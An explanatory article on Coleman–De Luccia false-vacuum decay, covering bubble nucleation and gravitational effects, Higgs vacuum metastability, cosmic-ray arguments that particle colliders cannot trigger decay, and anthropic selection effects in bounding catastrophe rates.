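# Coleman–De Luccia vacuum decay and arguments about man-made catastrophe

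## How a false vacuum decays and what Coleman and De Luccia added

Vacuum decay is a hypothetical process in which empty space changes into a different state with less energy. The change would begin in a tiny bubble and spread outwards at almost the speed of light. Inside the bubble, the particles and forces that make up ordinary matter would have different properties. In 1980, the physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia worked out how gravity affects this process. Physicists and philosophers have since used their result in arguments about whether a particle collider or some later technology could cause a catastrophe by starting the decay, and whether the long survival of the universe is evidence that it could not.

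### Fields, minima and tunnelling

Particle physics describes the world with fields, quantities that have a value at every point of space, as temperature has a value at every point of a room. Particles are ripples in these fields. The vacuum is the state with no ripples, at a minimum of energy, and the fields need not be zero there. The Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their mass, has a value of about 246 GeV throughout our vacuum, according to the Particle Data Group's *Status of Higgs Boson Physics* (2026). (A GeV is a billion electronvolts, roughly the rest energy of a proton. Physicists use it for masses and field values as well as energies.)

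The energy density of empty space, plotted against the value of one field, can form a curve with two dips of unequal depth. The deeper dip is the true vacuum, the state with the lowest energy. The shallower one is a false vacuum, which physicists also call metastable. A hill in the curve separates the two dips, so a field in the false vacuum returns there after any small disturbance.

In classical physics the field would stay in the shallower dip for ever. Quantum mechanics allows tunnelling, in which a particle has a small probability of appearing on the far side of a hill it lacks the energy to climb. The probability falls exponentially as the hill gets wider or higher. A field can also tunnel, but only in a small region, because the barrier to crossing everywhere at once would be infinitely large. This creates a bubble of true vacuum and leaves everything far away unchanged.

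Coleman (1977), in *Fate of the false vacuum*, compared vacuum decay to the boiling of a superheated liquid. Small bubbles of vapour constantly form in the liquid and collapse. Occasionally a bubble is large enough to grow, and it expands until the liquid has turned to vapour. In vacuum decay, quantum fluctuations cause the bubbles to form, rather than heat.

### The bubble without gravity

The energy of a bubble of radius ρ depends on two quantities. One is ε, the difference in energy density between the two vacua, which is the energy gained for each unit of volume converted. The other is S₁, the energy per unit area of the wall, where the field passes over the hill. If the wall is much thinner than the radius, the total energy is

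E = −(4π/3)ερ³ + 4πS₁ρ².

Physicists call this the thin-wall approximation, and it holds when the two vacua differ little in energy.

The surface cost dominates for small bubbles and the volume gain for large ones. The energy climbs to a peak at ρ = 2S₁/ε and falls after that. A bubble at rest below this radius shrinks away and one above it grows, so the peak marks the critical bubble, the smallest that grows. Making one takes an energy of 16πS₁³/3ε², and empty space has none to give. Tunnelling gets round the peak. Energy conservation still requires the new bubble to have the same total energy as the empty space it replaced, which is zero, and E comes back to zero at

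ρ₀ = 3S₁/ε.

A bubble that forms spontaneously therefore starts at this radius, half as large again as the critical one. (Coleman left open whether a collision between two very energetic particles could also make a bubble, the possibility behind the later fear of colliders.)

The number of bubbles that form per unit volume and unit time has the form

Γ/V = A·exp(−B/ħ),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, A is a factor from small fluctuations around the bubble, and B measures how hard the barrier is to cross. Coleman found B with a standard device for tunnelling problems, which is to treat time as imaginary. Time then behaves like a fourth dimension of space, and the easiest path through the barrier becomes a four-dimensional ball of true vacuum. Such a ball has volume π²ρ⁴/2 and surface 2π²ρ³, so

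B = −(π²/2)ερ⁴ + 2π²S₁ρ³.

The easiest path is the one for which B is stationary, meaning that a slight change in ρ leaves it the same. That happens at ρ₀ again, and there

B₀ = 27π²S₁⁴/2ε³.

Because B is in an exponent, modest changes in the physics change the decay rate enormously. If ε halves, B₀ rises eightfold, and a factor of e⁻¹⁰⁰ becomes e⁻⁸⁰⁰.

Coleman credited the first quantitative attempt at such a theory to Voloshin, Kobzarev and Okun. They assumed a spherical bubble with a thin wall, while he derived one from the field equations. The two treatments disagreed on some points.

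The bubble's radius r at time t after it forms is given by r² = ρ₀² + c²t², where ρ₀ is its initial radius and c is the speed of light. The wall starts from rest and is moving at 99.5% of c when the bubble reaches ten times its initial radius. Coleman expected ρ₀ to be around a femtometre, about the size of a proton, give or take a few powers of ten, so the acceleration is over almost at once. The acceleration is so violent because all the energy released by the conversion goes into the wall. Coleman found that the expansion leaves only true vacuum behind, with no hot sea of particles.

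An observer in the bubble's path would have no useful warning. Light from the bubble's formation would reach the observer before the wall by about the time light takes to cross the bubble's initial radius ρ₀, which is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds if ρ₀ is one femtometre.

### What gravity changes

Gravity is far too weak to matter at the scale of a proton, and Coleman and De Luccia (1980), in *Gravitational effects on and of vacuum decay*, conceded that including it looks pointless at first. Their reason for doing so was what happens later. The energy released grows with the volume of the bubble, and so does the corresponding Schwarzschild radius, the radius within which that much energy would form a black hole. At some size the Schwarzschild radius catches up with the bubble itself. In units where c and ħ equal one, and with G for Newton's constant, this happens at

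Λ = (8πGε/3)^(−1/2).

Λ is a length here, though cosmologists use the same letter for the cosmological constant. It is about 0.8 km for ε = (1 GeV)⁴, which is several hundred times the energy density of an atomic nucleus, and about 8 cm for ε = (100 GeV)⁴.

With gravity, it also matters where the zero of energy lies. Without gravity only differences in energy have any effect, but with it the energy density of empty space itself curves space-time and acts as a cosmological constant. If we live in a false vacuum that has yet to decay, and its energy density is zero, then the true vacuum has energy density −ε. For this case the thin-wall calculation gives

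ρ = ρ₀/[1 − (ρ₀/2Λ)²] and B = B₀/[1 − (ρ₀/2Λ)²]².

Gravity makes the bubble larger and the decay rarer. If ρ₀ = Λ, the bracket is 3/4, so the radius grows by a third and B rises by a factor of 16/9, or 1.78. If B₀/ħ had been 100, the exponential factor in the rate would fall by a factor of about 10³⁴. At ρ₀ = 2Λ the bracket reaches zero, the radius becomes infinite, and decay stops. For a given wall, this happens when ε falls to 6πGS₁², and the false vacuum is stable for any smaller ε.

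Negative energy density curves space so that a sphere of given surface area encloses less volume than in flat space. The bubble therefore gains less energy from its volume, while its wall requires as much as before, so it has to be bigger for the two to cancel. When gravity is weak, the bubble's own gravitational attraction lowers its energy by περ₀⁵/15Λ², but the reduced volume raises it by 2περ₀⁵/5Λ², six times as much. Without gravity, a large enough bubble always releases enough energy to form its wall, however small ε is. Gravity changes this because volume no longer outgrows area in the same way. Extra size eventually stops helping, and if ε is small enough, no bubble of any size has zero energy.

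Coleman and De Luccia thought this effect on the decay rate was negligible in any conceivable application, and admitted that they had calculated it mainly because they could. For a bubble with a radius of one femtometre and Λ = 0.8 km, (ρ₀/2Λ)² is about 4 × 10⁻³⁷, which supports their view.

Gravity also doesn't change how the bubble grows as seen from outside. The negative energy of the interior and the positive energy of the wall still add up to zero, so there is no gravitational field at the wall's outer edge to speed it up or slow it down. Anyone outside would meet the wall at the same speed, and with the same lack of warning, as in Coleman's 1977 paper.

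### Why the interior collapses

The inside of the bubble is a small anti-de Sitter universe, meaning a space-time that contains only a constant negative energy density. Its scale varies as Λ·sin(τ/Λ), where τ is the time on a clock carried along inside. It expands, stops, contracts and returns to zero size at τ = πΛ, which is about 8 microseconds for Λ = 0.8 km.

In a perfectly uniform interior, the scale's return to zero would be a harmless artefact of the coordinates, like the meeting of the meridians at the North Pole. But a real interior is slightly imperfect. The field at the bubble's centre misses the bottom of the true-vacuum dip by an exponentially small amount, so it oscillates about the bottom. The amplitude of the oscillation is proportional to the scale to the power −3/2, so it shrinks while the interior expands and grows while it contracts. Near the end of the contraction the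 oscillation is no longer small, and its energy creates a real singularity. Coleman and De Luccia could not rule out that the collapse might fail for a few special values of ε, but they gave this little weight because other small corrections, such as a trace of matter, would bring the collapse back.

Coleman and De Luccia calculated that the new vacuum would collapse in microseconds or less. They remarked that this removed the comfort of thinking it might one day contain, if not life as we know it, at least "structures capable of knowing joy".

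The 1980 paper adds to arguments about catastrophe by showing that nothing could live in the converted region after the decay. Even without gravity, the decay would kill everything in its path, because a new vacuum has new constants of nature and chemistry as we know it would be impossible. Including gravity leaves the probability of that loss almost unchanged, but it makes the interior of the region collapse, so no later life could arise there to offset the loss.

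### What the result depends on

Coleman and two colleagues had proved that, without gravity, the easiest path through the barrier has full four-dimensional rotational symmetry. In 1980 he and De Luccia had no such theorem for the case with gravity, so they assumed the symmetry. They thought exceptions unlikely, but warned that if a less symmetric path had a lower B, it would dominate the decay and overturn their conclusions. They also could not rule out decay without a bubble.

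Their formulas for the radius and the rate apply only when the wall is much thinner than both the bubble's radius and Λ. The collapse occurs only if the new vacuum has negative energy density. Coleman and De Luccia also worked out decay from positive energy density to zero, which would be our history if an earlier false vacuum had decayed into the present one. In that case, the signs in the brackets change, gravity makes decay more likely, and the interior is ordinary flat space that does not collapse.

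Coleman and De Luccia took today's cosmological constant to be zero, as the evidence of 1980 suggested. Astronomers have since found that it is slightly positive. This hardly affects the argument as long as ε is larger than that value, because the new vacuum's energy density is then still negative. A new vacuum with zero or slightly positive energy density would not collapse.

### Whether our own vacuum is false

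Vacuum decay requires a lower vacuum, and the main evidence that one exists comes from the Higgs field. At large field values φ, the field's energy density is roughly λφ⁴/4, where λ, the self-coupling, measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. λ changes with the energy scale, and the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, drives it down as the scale rises. If λ becomes negative, the energy curve turns over and drops below our vacuum. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, 2026) reports that λ crosses zero near 10¹⁰ GeV in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles.

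That figure took decades to calculate. Physicists compute the change in λ as a series of ever finer corrections, which they count in "loops". Bednyakov, Fedoruk and Kazakov (2025), in *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM*, compared the results at successive loop orders, along with the probability P that a bubble would have formed somewhere in our past light cone (all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now).

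| Order of calculation | Scale where λ turns negative | log₁₀ P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One loop | 2.5 × 10⁵ GeV | +103 |
| Two loops | 2.4 × 10⁸ GeV | −219 ± 48 |
| Three loops | 0.8 × 10¹⁰ GeV | −574 ± 152 |

A probability cannot exceed one, so the first row means that the vacuum would have decayed long ago. That result, from the crudest version of the theory, contradicts our existence. Refining the theory makes decay up to now almost impossible. The four-loop terms known so far change the result very little. At three loops, the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the measured inputs and allows a crossing scale from about 3 × 10⁹ to 2.4 × 10¹⁰ GeV.

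Bednyakov and his co-authors used a rough constant for the factor A. Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024), in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, calculated it in full and corrected a counting mistake in earlier work. They found a rate of 10⁻⁸⁷¹ per billion years per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is about 3.3 billion light years). Our past light cone holds about 160 such units, so the chance that decay would have happened by now is about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹. The error ranges for the exponents −869 and −574 overlap despite the large gap between them, and either value implies a lifetime immensely longer than the age of the universe.

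Neither calculation assumes a thin wall. In the Higgs case, the energy keeps dropping beyond the barrier, so the two vacua differ greatly in energy, and the most likely bubble has a smooth profile about 10⁻³³ metres across. Coleman and De Luccia's formulas for the bubble's radius and the decay rate do not apply to it, though the energy density inside would again be negative.

Whether our vacuum is false depends largely on the mass of the top quark. According to Baer and Barger, absolute stability requires a mass below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. The most precise direct measurement is 172.60 ± 0.27 GeV, according to the Particle Data Group's latest review, as cited by Zhang (2026) in *Gauge Field Fluctuations Protect the Higgs Vacuum When a Small Universe Begins*. Taken at face value, that is about two standard deviations above the limit. But the limit applies to the "pole mass", which has an exact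 theoretical definition, whereas direct measurements determine a parameter in simulation software. According to calibrations, the two differ by 0.35 to 0.9 GeV. Pole masses that physicists extract from production rates average 172.1 ± 0.6 GeV, within about one standard deviation of stability. A separate fit gives 172.81 ± 0.26 GeV, about 2.6 standard deviations above the limit. Baer and Barger conclude that the answer depends on which value one uses, and *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) also finds that present data cannot rule out stability.

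In the calculation by Baratella and colleagues, uncertainty in the top mass shifts the exponent of −871 up by 175 or down by 253. Uncertainty in the strength of the strong nuclear force shifts it more, up by 209 or down by 330, and uncertainty in the Higgs mass shifts it by less than 40 either way.

A short-lived vacuum would require a top quark mass above about 177.7 GeV, according to the bound Zhang cites, and no current measurement is close to that. So within the Standard Model, the plausible options are a stable vacuum and an extremely long-lived false one, and the measurements somewhat favour the false one.

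The calculation assumes that the Standard Model holds at energies far beyond any at which anyone has tested it. New particles that interact with the Higgs field could remove the instability, and Zhang notes that effects from the Planck scale, where quantum gravity becomes important, could change the lifetime drastically. Even close to our own vacuum, experiments have barely tested the shape of the energy curve. The strength of the interaction among three Higgs bosons depends directly on that shape, and the Particle Data Group (2026) gives its measured value as 3.8 (+2.1, −4.0) times the predicted value.

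## The cosmic-ray argument that colliders are safe

The fear that a collider might start a bubble is about as old as the theory of vacuum decay. Lev Okun and two colleagues in Moscow published their version of the theory in 1974, three years before Coleman's. Okun recalled in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* (2002) that his "back shivered" when he first thought that a collider might set off the decay. He reassured himself that every possible collision had already happened in the hot early universe. A few months later he told Andrei Sakharov, who replied that such theoretical work "should be forbidden" and rejected the reassurance: "Nobody had collided two nuclei of lead." Sakharov had a point, because lead formed in stars, long after the early universe had cooled.

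Turner and Wilczek (1982), in *Is our vacuum metastable?*, argued that our vacuum could be a false one with a lifetime much longer than the age of the universe. They also noted that energy densities in laboratories and in present astrophysical environments are far below the barriers between vacua. This is some evidence that colliders are safe, but it depends on a theory of the barriers, and theories of physics at untested energies can be wrong.

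### The argument of Hut and Rees

In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees found an argument that does not depend on the barrier at all. It goes as follows:

1. A bubble that started anywhere in our past light cone would have reached us by now, and we are still here.
2. Cosmic rays have collided within our past light cone at energies at least as high as the collider's.
3. They have done so far more often than the collider ever will.
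4. So if such collisions had any appreciable chance of starting a bubble, one would have done so already. The collider adds no appreciable risk.

Premise 1 holds because the wall travels only just behind the light from the bubble's formation. This also means that nobody can watch a bubble from a distance, so seeing intact galaxies through a telescope adds almost nothing to the case. *Safety of the LHC*, CERN's public summary, nevertheless appeals to the absence of bubbles anywhere in the visible universe. The evidence is that we exist, but one objection is that nobody would be around to report it if a bubble had reached us.

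The energies in premise 2 depend on what the cosmic ray hits. When a proton of energy E strikes a proton at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, and the centre-of-mass energy is only about √(2Emc²), where mc² is the proton's rest energy. The most energetic cosmic rays carry about 10¹¹ GeV, so their collisions with protons in the atmosphere have a centre-of-mass energy of about 4 × 10⁵ GeV. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN has a design energy of 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV, about a thirtieth of that.

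Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that accelerators later this century could exceed 10⁶ GeV, roughly the upper limit for collisions in the atmosphere, creating conditions without natural precedent on Earth. Hut and Rees therefore counted collisions between two cosmic rays in open space, since nearly all the energy of both particles is available when they collide head-on. They estimated that some 10⁵ collisions at 10¹¹ GeV or more, seven million times the energy of the LHC, have occurred in our past light cone without triggering vacuum decay.

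As a count, though, 10⁵ is small. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was expecting about 10¹⁷ collisions. If each of N natural collisions has a probability p of starting a bubble, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Np),

so our survival counts heavily against any p much larger than 1/N. With N = 10⁵, that leaves room for a p of one in a million, which would be no comfort to anyone planning 10¹⁷ collisions. What rescues the argument is that cosmic rays of lower energy are vastly more common. The right N for a given machine is the number of natural collisions at or above that machine's own energy, and if the machine makes n collisions, its total risk is at most about n/N.

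### Why heavy nuclei needed their own count

None of this answers Sakharov, because Hut and Rees considered collisions between elementary particles. Some accelerators collide heavy nuclei, and it is not obvious which kind of collision is more likely to start a bubble. Two protons can concentrate more energy at one point. Two gold nuclei, each containing a total of 197 protons and neutrons, heat a region about eight times as wide as a proton. If the critical bubble is wider than a proton, a large region of moderately high energy might conceivably start one even if a smaller, hotter region could not.

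Hut extended the count to heavy nuclei in a talk given at Brookhaven National Laboratory and published in 1984. He again found no reason to worry, but thought it would be interesting to learn which nuclei make up the highest-energy cosmic rays, since this would sharpen the limits.

The question became practical in 1999, when Brookhaven was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, among them Wilczek, to review the disaster scenarios then circulating. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) begins by correcting the misunderstanding that a collision's total energy measures its danger. A gold-gold collision at RHIC has a total energy of about 40,000 GeV, more than at any earlier accelerator, but a baseball thrown at 40 metres per second carries about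 20 million times as much. To be dangerous, the energy has to be in a very small volume, so a better measure is the energy of the quarks and gluons that actually collide. By that measure, earlier accelerators had already gone further than RHIC would.

Theory also suggested that a transition would require far higher energy densities than RHIC's. But Busza and colleagues conceded that a "compelling, unequivocal bound" was hard to get from theory alone, and for the vacuum they relied on an updated version of Hut's count. The number of collisions in our past light cone between two nuclei of the same kind is roughly

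N ~ 10⁴⁷ · (Γ(A)/Γ(Fe))² · (56/A)^2.7 · (100 GeV/E)^3.4.

Here A is the number of protons and neutrons in the nucleus, Γ(A)/Γ(Fe) is the nucleus's abundance in cosmic rays relative to iron, and E is each nucleus's energy per proton or neutron in the centre-of-mass frame. RHIC's full energy is E = 100 GeV. The abundance is squared because both colliding nuclei must be of the rare kind. The last exponent is 3.4 because the flux of cosmic rays above a given energy falls as E^−1.7, and both nuclei must have enough energy. The collision rate falls so steeply with energy that about half of the collisions above 100 GeV are below 123 GeV. Most of the natural collisions therefore closely resemble RHIC's, which addresses the concern that some special feature of RHIC's energy range might matter more than high energy itself.

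For iron the formula gives 10⁴⁷ collisions. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years at full intensity, and dividing this by 10⁴⁷ gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that any of RHIC's collisions would trigger the transition. Busza and colleagues describe this figure as the probability for an iron-iron collision, but the bound for a single collision is about 10⁻⁴⁷.

Gold is much rarer than iron. Busza and colleagues estimated the combined abundance of all very heavy nuclei at 10⁻⁵ of iron's. Because this ratio is squared, their bound for gold is weaker than the one for iron by a factor of 10¹⁰, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

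This figure omits the mass factor in the paper's own formula, (56/197)^2.7 for gold, or about 1/30. Including it lowers the number of natural collisions from 10³⁷ to 3 × 10³⁵ and weakens the bound to 6 × 10⁻²⁵. The omission does not matter in practice, because other measurements put the abundance of heavy nuclei as high as 10⁻⁴, which would strengthen the bound a hundredfold and more than offset the correction.

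The argument is weaker on the abundance of heavy nuclei, because nobody had measured nuclei much heavier than iron in cosmic rays above 10 GeV per proton or neutron. The abundance at 100 GeV has to be extrapolated, which is reasonable because the heavy nuclei in lower-energy cosmic rays occur in about the same proportions as in the solar system. Heavy nuclei would have to be about a trillion times rarer at 100 GeV than the extrapolation assumes for natural collisions to be as few as RHIC's. Okun allowed for abundances as low as 10⁻¹⁰ of iron's and still found a huge safety factor, which is about 10¹⁴ with the mass factor included.

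### The count for the LHC

CERN commissioned *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) to examine the safety of its new machine. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) updated that study shortly before the LHC started. Unlike Hut, it counted cosmic rays that hit planets and stars. Because these targets are at rest, a cosmic ray needs an energy of 10⁸ GeV to match the LHC's collision energy.

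About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays of at least that energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth per second. Over the Earth's entire surface and 4.5-billion-year history, they have produced more than 3 × 10²² collisions, about a hundred thousand times as many as the LHC was planned to produce in its lifetime. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so its collisions are equivalent to a billion LHC programmes. With about 10¹¹ stars in our galaxy and about 10¹¹ similar galaxies in the visible universe, the total is equivalent to some 10³¹ LHC programmes, and it grows by another 3 × 10¹³ every second.

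Ellis and colleagues note that the total would be smaller if the cosmic rays were nuclei instead of protons, by a factor of about 56 if they were all iron. Vacuum bubbles require a further correction that Ellis and colleagues do not make. Collisions in a distant galaxy count only if they happened early enough for a bubble to have reached us, and many of the 10³¹ programmes took place too late. Even if the two corrections together reduced the total by several powers of ten, the margin would remain enormous.

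Ellis and colleagues argue briefly that if LHC collisions could produce vacuum bubbles, so could cosmic rays, and those bubbles would have consumed large parts of the visible universe billions of years ago. They give no separate bubble estimate for the lead nuclei that the LHC also collides, but the RHIC formula can be used to make one. They estimate the total number of lead collisions to be on the order of 10¹¹, at about 2,800 GeV per proton or neutron. Using the abundance assumed for gold, the formula gives about 3.5 × 10³⁰ natural collisions at that energy.

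| Collisions | Made by the collider | Made by nature | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RHIC, with iron standing in for gold | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10⁴⁷ | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| RHIC, gold | 2 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10³⁵ | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| LHC, protons | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁴⁸ | 10⁻³¹ |
| LHC, lead | 10¹¹ | 3.5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Lead at the LHC has the smallest margin in the table and the longest extrapolation, from 10 GeV to 2,800 GeV. Sakharov therefore picked the hardest case, but a ratio of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ gives little reason for concern.

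### Why the speed of the products does not matter

Critics of collider safety have a good objection to the cosmic-ray argument in general. Cosmic-ray collisions and LHC collisions of matching energy are equivalent by special relativity, but their products end up in different places. Two LHC beams meet head-on with equal energy, so any heavy products tend to move slowly. When a cosmic ray hits a proton at rest, the products keep moving. At the energy that matches the LHC, the centre of mass of the collision moves within about one part in a hundred million of the speed of light.

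Some speculative theories allow the LHC to make microscopic black holes. If such black holes were stable and had no electric charge, those made by cosmic rays would move fast enough to pass through the Earth and escape into space, whereas one made at the LHC might stay and slowly absorb matter. The Earth's survival is therefore little evidence that black holes made at the LHC would be harmless. Ellis and colleagues relied instead on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes and which astronomers observe to be intact.

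A vacuum bubble doesn't have to stop in order to grow, because it expands by converting empty space. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, an assessment of the 2008 review for CERN's governing council, states that a bubble's velocity is irrelevant once it has formed, since it would expand whatever its state of motion. This is because the vacuum looks the same to every observer in uniform motion. A bubble that starts out fast meets the same false vacuum as one at rest, and its wall approaches the speed of light either way. The objection about speed also doesn't apply to Hut and Rees's original count, which includes head-on collisions in space between cosmic rays of similar energy, much like those in a collider.

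### How far up in energy the argument goes

The CERN Scientific Policy Committee concluded that the LHC could not disrupt the vacuum and declared itself "completely confident" that no future accelerator could either, because head-on cosmic-ray collisions reach energies far beyond those of any Earth-based experiment.

The claim that cosmic rays show colliders are safe seems right for any machine now in prospect, but Hut and Rees's numbers can't support it for all future accelerators. Their count of cosmic-ray collisions stops at a maximum energy and includes few collisions near it. The 10⁵ collisions they count at 10¹¹ GeV would give little assurance about a machine that made 10¹⁷ collisions at the same energy, since n/N, the ratio of machine collisions to cosmic-ray collisions, would be far above one. Such a machine is a very distant prospect.

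The true number of natural collisions may be much higher. Hut and Rees counted cosmic rays that meet by chance in nearly empty space. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, considered the places where cosmic rays get their energy, which may be compact objects such as magnetars (neutron stars with extreme magnetic fields) or the active centres of galaxies. Particles in such places are crowded together and collide far more often. Strumia concludes that the number of collisions there is probably tens of orders of magnitude higher than the usual estimate for open space. An increase of twenty orders of magnitude would turn 10⁵ into 10²⁵ and lower the ratio for the imagined machine to 10⁻⁸. The higher estimate depends on the sources being compact, which astronomers have not established. Strumia also argues, on separate grounds, that collisions between two particles are a very poor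 way to start a bubble at any energy.

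## What survival and very small probabilities can show

The cosmic-ray argument starts from the fact that we are still here. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that this fact may be much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Anyone who looks back over their own planet's history will find that it survived, however few planets do. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can make the observation. Tegmark and Bostrom gave the extreme example that vacuum decay might sterilise a typical part of the universe every 10,000 years, and ours might have been lucky so far. Our past would then look just as it does, but we would probably not survive much longer.

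If they are right, a count of 10⁴⁷ harmless collisions loses much of its force.

### Why vacuum decay is the hardest case

For most disasters, we can easily get round the problem by looking at places whose destruction we would have survived. Suppose cosmic rays could turn a planet into a black hole, or into strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary nuclei on contact. A converted planet would keep its mass and still pull on its neighbours, so astronomers would notice it. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has been converted in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers also see planets around other stars block some of the starlight as they pass in front, so those planets have not collapsed either. If the destruction spread more slowly than light, we would see growing dark spheres in the sky.

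Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because nobody can see a bubble before it arrives.

### The evidence of a late Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom's remedy relies on when the Earth formed. Suppose sterilising events strike any given region at an average rate of 1/τ, so that the region has a probability exp(−t/τ) of surviving until time t after the Big Bang. If τ is short, few regions survive long enough to produce observers on planets that formed late, and most observers live on planets that formed early. The Earth, which formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, would then be unusually late for a planet with observers.

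Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, and let s be the further time that observers take to evolve. The region has to last until t + s, and the probability of that is

exp(−(t + s)/τ) = exp(−t/τ)·exp(−s/τ).

The factor containing s is the same for early and late planets, so it cancels when we compare them, and we don't need to know how long intelligence takes to evolve. The formation dates of observers' planets therefore follow f(t)·exp(−t/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

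Suppose there are two equal groups of planets, one formed at 5 billion years and the other at 9 billion. The later group's regions have to last 4 billion years longer. If τ is 1 billion years, the chance of lasting the extra time is exp(−4), or 0.018, and fewer than 2% of the planets with observers belong to the later group. If τ is 10 billion years, the chance is exp(−0.4), or 0.67, and the later group's share is 40%. Living on a late planet is therefore strong evidence against the shorter τ but hardly any against the longer one.

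For the real f(t), Tegmark and Bostrom used an estimate by Charles Lineweaver and two colleagues, based on simulations that include the build-up of heavy elements, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. If τ were small, a planet forming as late as the Earth did would be very improbable. This allowed them to infer that τ exceeds 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, 1.6 billion with 99% and 1.1 billion with 99.9%. They concluded that exogenous catastrophes, their term for those whose rate does not depend on what humans do, sterilise a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

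They then applied this limit to colliders. The RHIC review suggested that nature would trigger any of the feared disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would. If nature triggers one at most once in 10⁹ years, a collider would do so at most once in 10¹² years, so the risk is at most 10⁻¹² a year.

The factor of 1,000 is far too small for vacuum decay, because it has to cover black holes and strange matter too. With τ at 1.1 billion years, an average region would have met about 12 sterilising events in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, compared with about one at most under the simple collision count. Allowing for the selection effect therefore weakens the bounds from that count by a factor of about 12, raising the figure for gold at RHIC from 6 × 10⁻²⁵ to roughly 7 × 10⁻²⁴.

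None of these arguments limits the risk from dangerous technology in general. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit applies to a man-made disaster only if the same process happens more often in nature. They exclude disasters that only technology makes possible, such as nuclear annihilation, engineered microbes and nanotechnology.

### How well the assumptions hold

The numerical assumptions matter little. Tegmark and Bostrom thought the planet-formation estimate could shift their results by about 20%, and variations in the density of matter between regions by about 10%. They also treated the rate of catastrophe as constant, which is not quite right for vacuum decay. The chance that a bubble has reached us depends on the size of our past light cone, which grew as the fourth power of time for most of cosmic history. The astrophysicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to them that the chance of survival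 would then fall as exp(−(t/τ)⁴), a much sharper cut-off that makes Earth's late formation even harder to explain. They kept the constant rate to be cautious.

The assumption that we are typical observers is more open to doubt. The method treats the Earth's formation date as a random draw from the formation dates of all planets with observers. If intelligent life could evolve only on planets that formed late, for a reason not included in the estimate of f(t), the Earth's late formation would be unsurprising whatever the value of τ.

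In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent objected to the central inference, arguing that frequent destruction of planets does not imply that most civilisations arose early. This is correct for disasters that strike planets one at a time. Such a disaster cannot strike a planet that has yet to form, so a late planet has run no extra risk and the factor exp(−t/τ) disappears. A vacuum bubble is different because it also prevents planets from forming later in the region it converts. Kent withdrew the note after two days. In an extended version of their paper dated the day of the withdrawal, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and two others for "spotting loopholes" in the first version. The extended version uses the late-Earth argument for vacuum decay and the survival of other planets and stars for the slower disasters.

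Tegmark and Bostrom's limit still allows the vacuum to decay fairly soon in cosmic terms. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) considers one reason to expect this. In a universe that expands forever, random fluctuations would eventually produce infinitely many short-lived observers, who would vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and vacuum decay would prevent that. The paper estimates a minimum expected death toll of about seven people per century in a population of seven billion, which corresponds to a chance of about 10⁻¹¹ a year that everyone dies. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit is about a hundred times higher. The paper concludes that no observation at a finite time could rule out a decaying universe, though a sufficiently late one would be strong statistical evidence against such a high decay rate.

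### Whether survival is evidence after all

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom introduced the term "anthropic shadow" for the past catastrophes that nobody could discover because nobody would have survived them. They argued that the historical record can't be trusted at all as evidence about events certain to extinguish humanity. Later writers have questioned whether this selection effect needs a remedy. Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) argues that the record is perfectly good evidence about such events.

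The argument for an anthropic shadow can be compared to fishing with a net. A net with six-inch holes catches only fish longer than six inches, so the catch does not show that the pond has no smaller ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has such holes. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the wide holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, observers must have a long past free of catastrophe, but they are unlikely to exist this late if catastrophes are common. Their existence is therefore evidence that catastrophes are rare.

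Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on a Mars that faces no danger. Jill studies Earth's record, finds that no supervolcano has ended life there, and concludes that such eruptions are rare. Jack and Jill have the same information, except that each knows which of the two they are. Thomas sees no reason why that difference should change the estimate.

Thomas argues that Tegmark and Bostrom were wrong to take the evolution of observers for granted and consider only the evidence from the date of Earth's formation. If survival counts as evidence, the calculation is simpler. A region with a mean lifetime of τ billion years survives 13.7 billion years with probability exp(−13.7/τ), which is below 5% unless τ exceeds about 4.5. The same formula gives the limits at higher confidence.

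| Confidence | Minimum τ from the Earth's late formation | Minimum τ from survival alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

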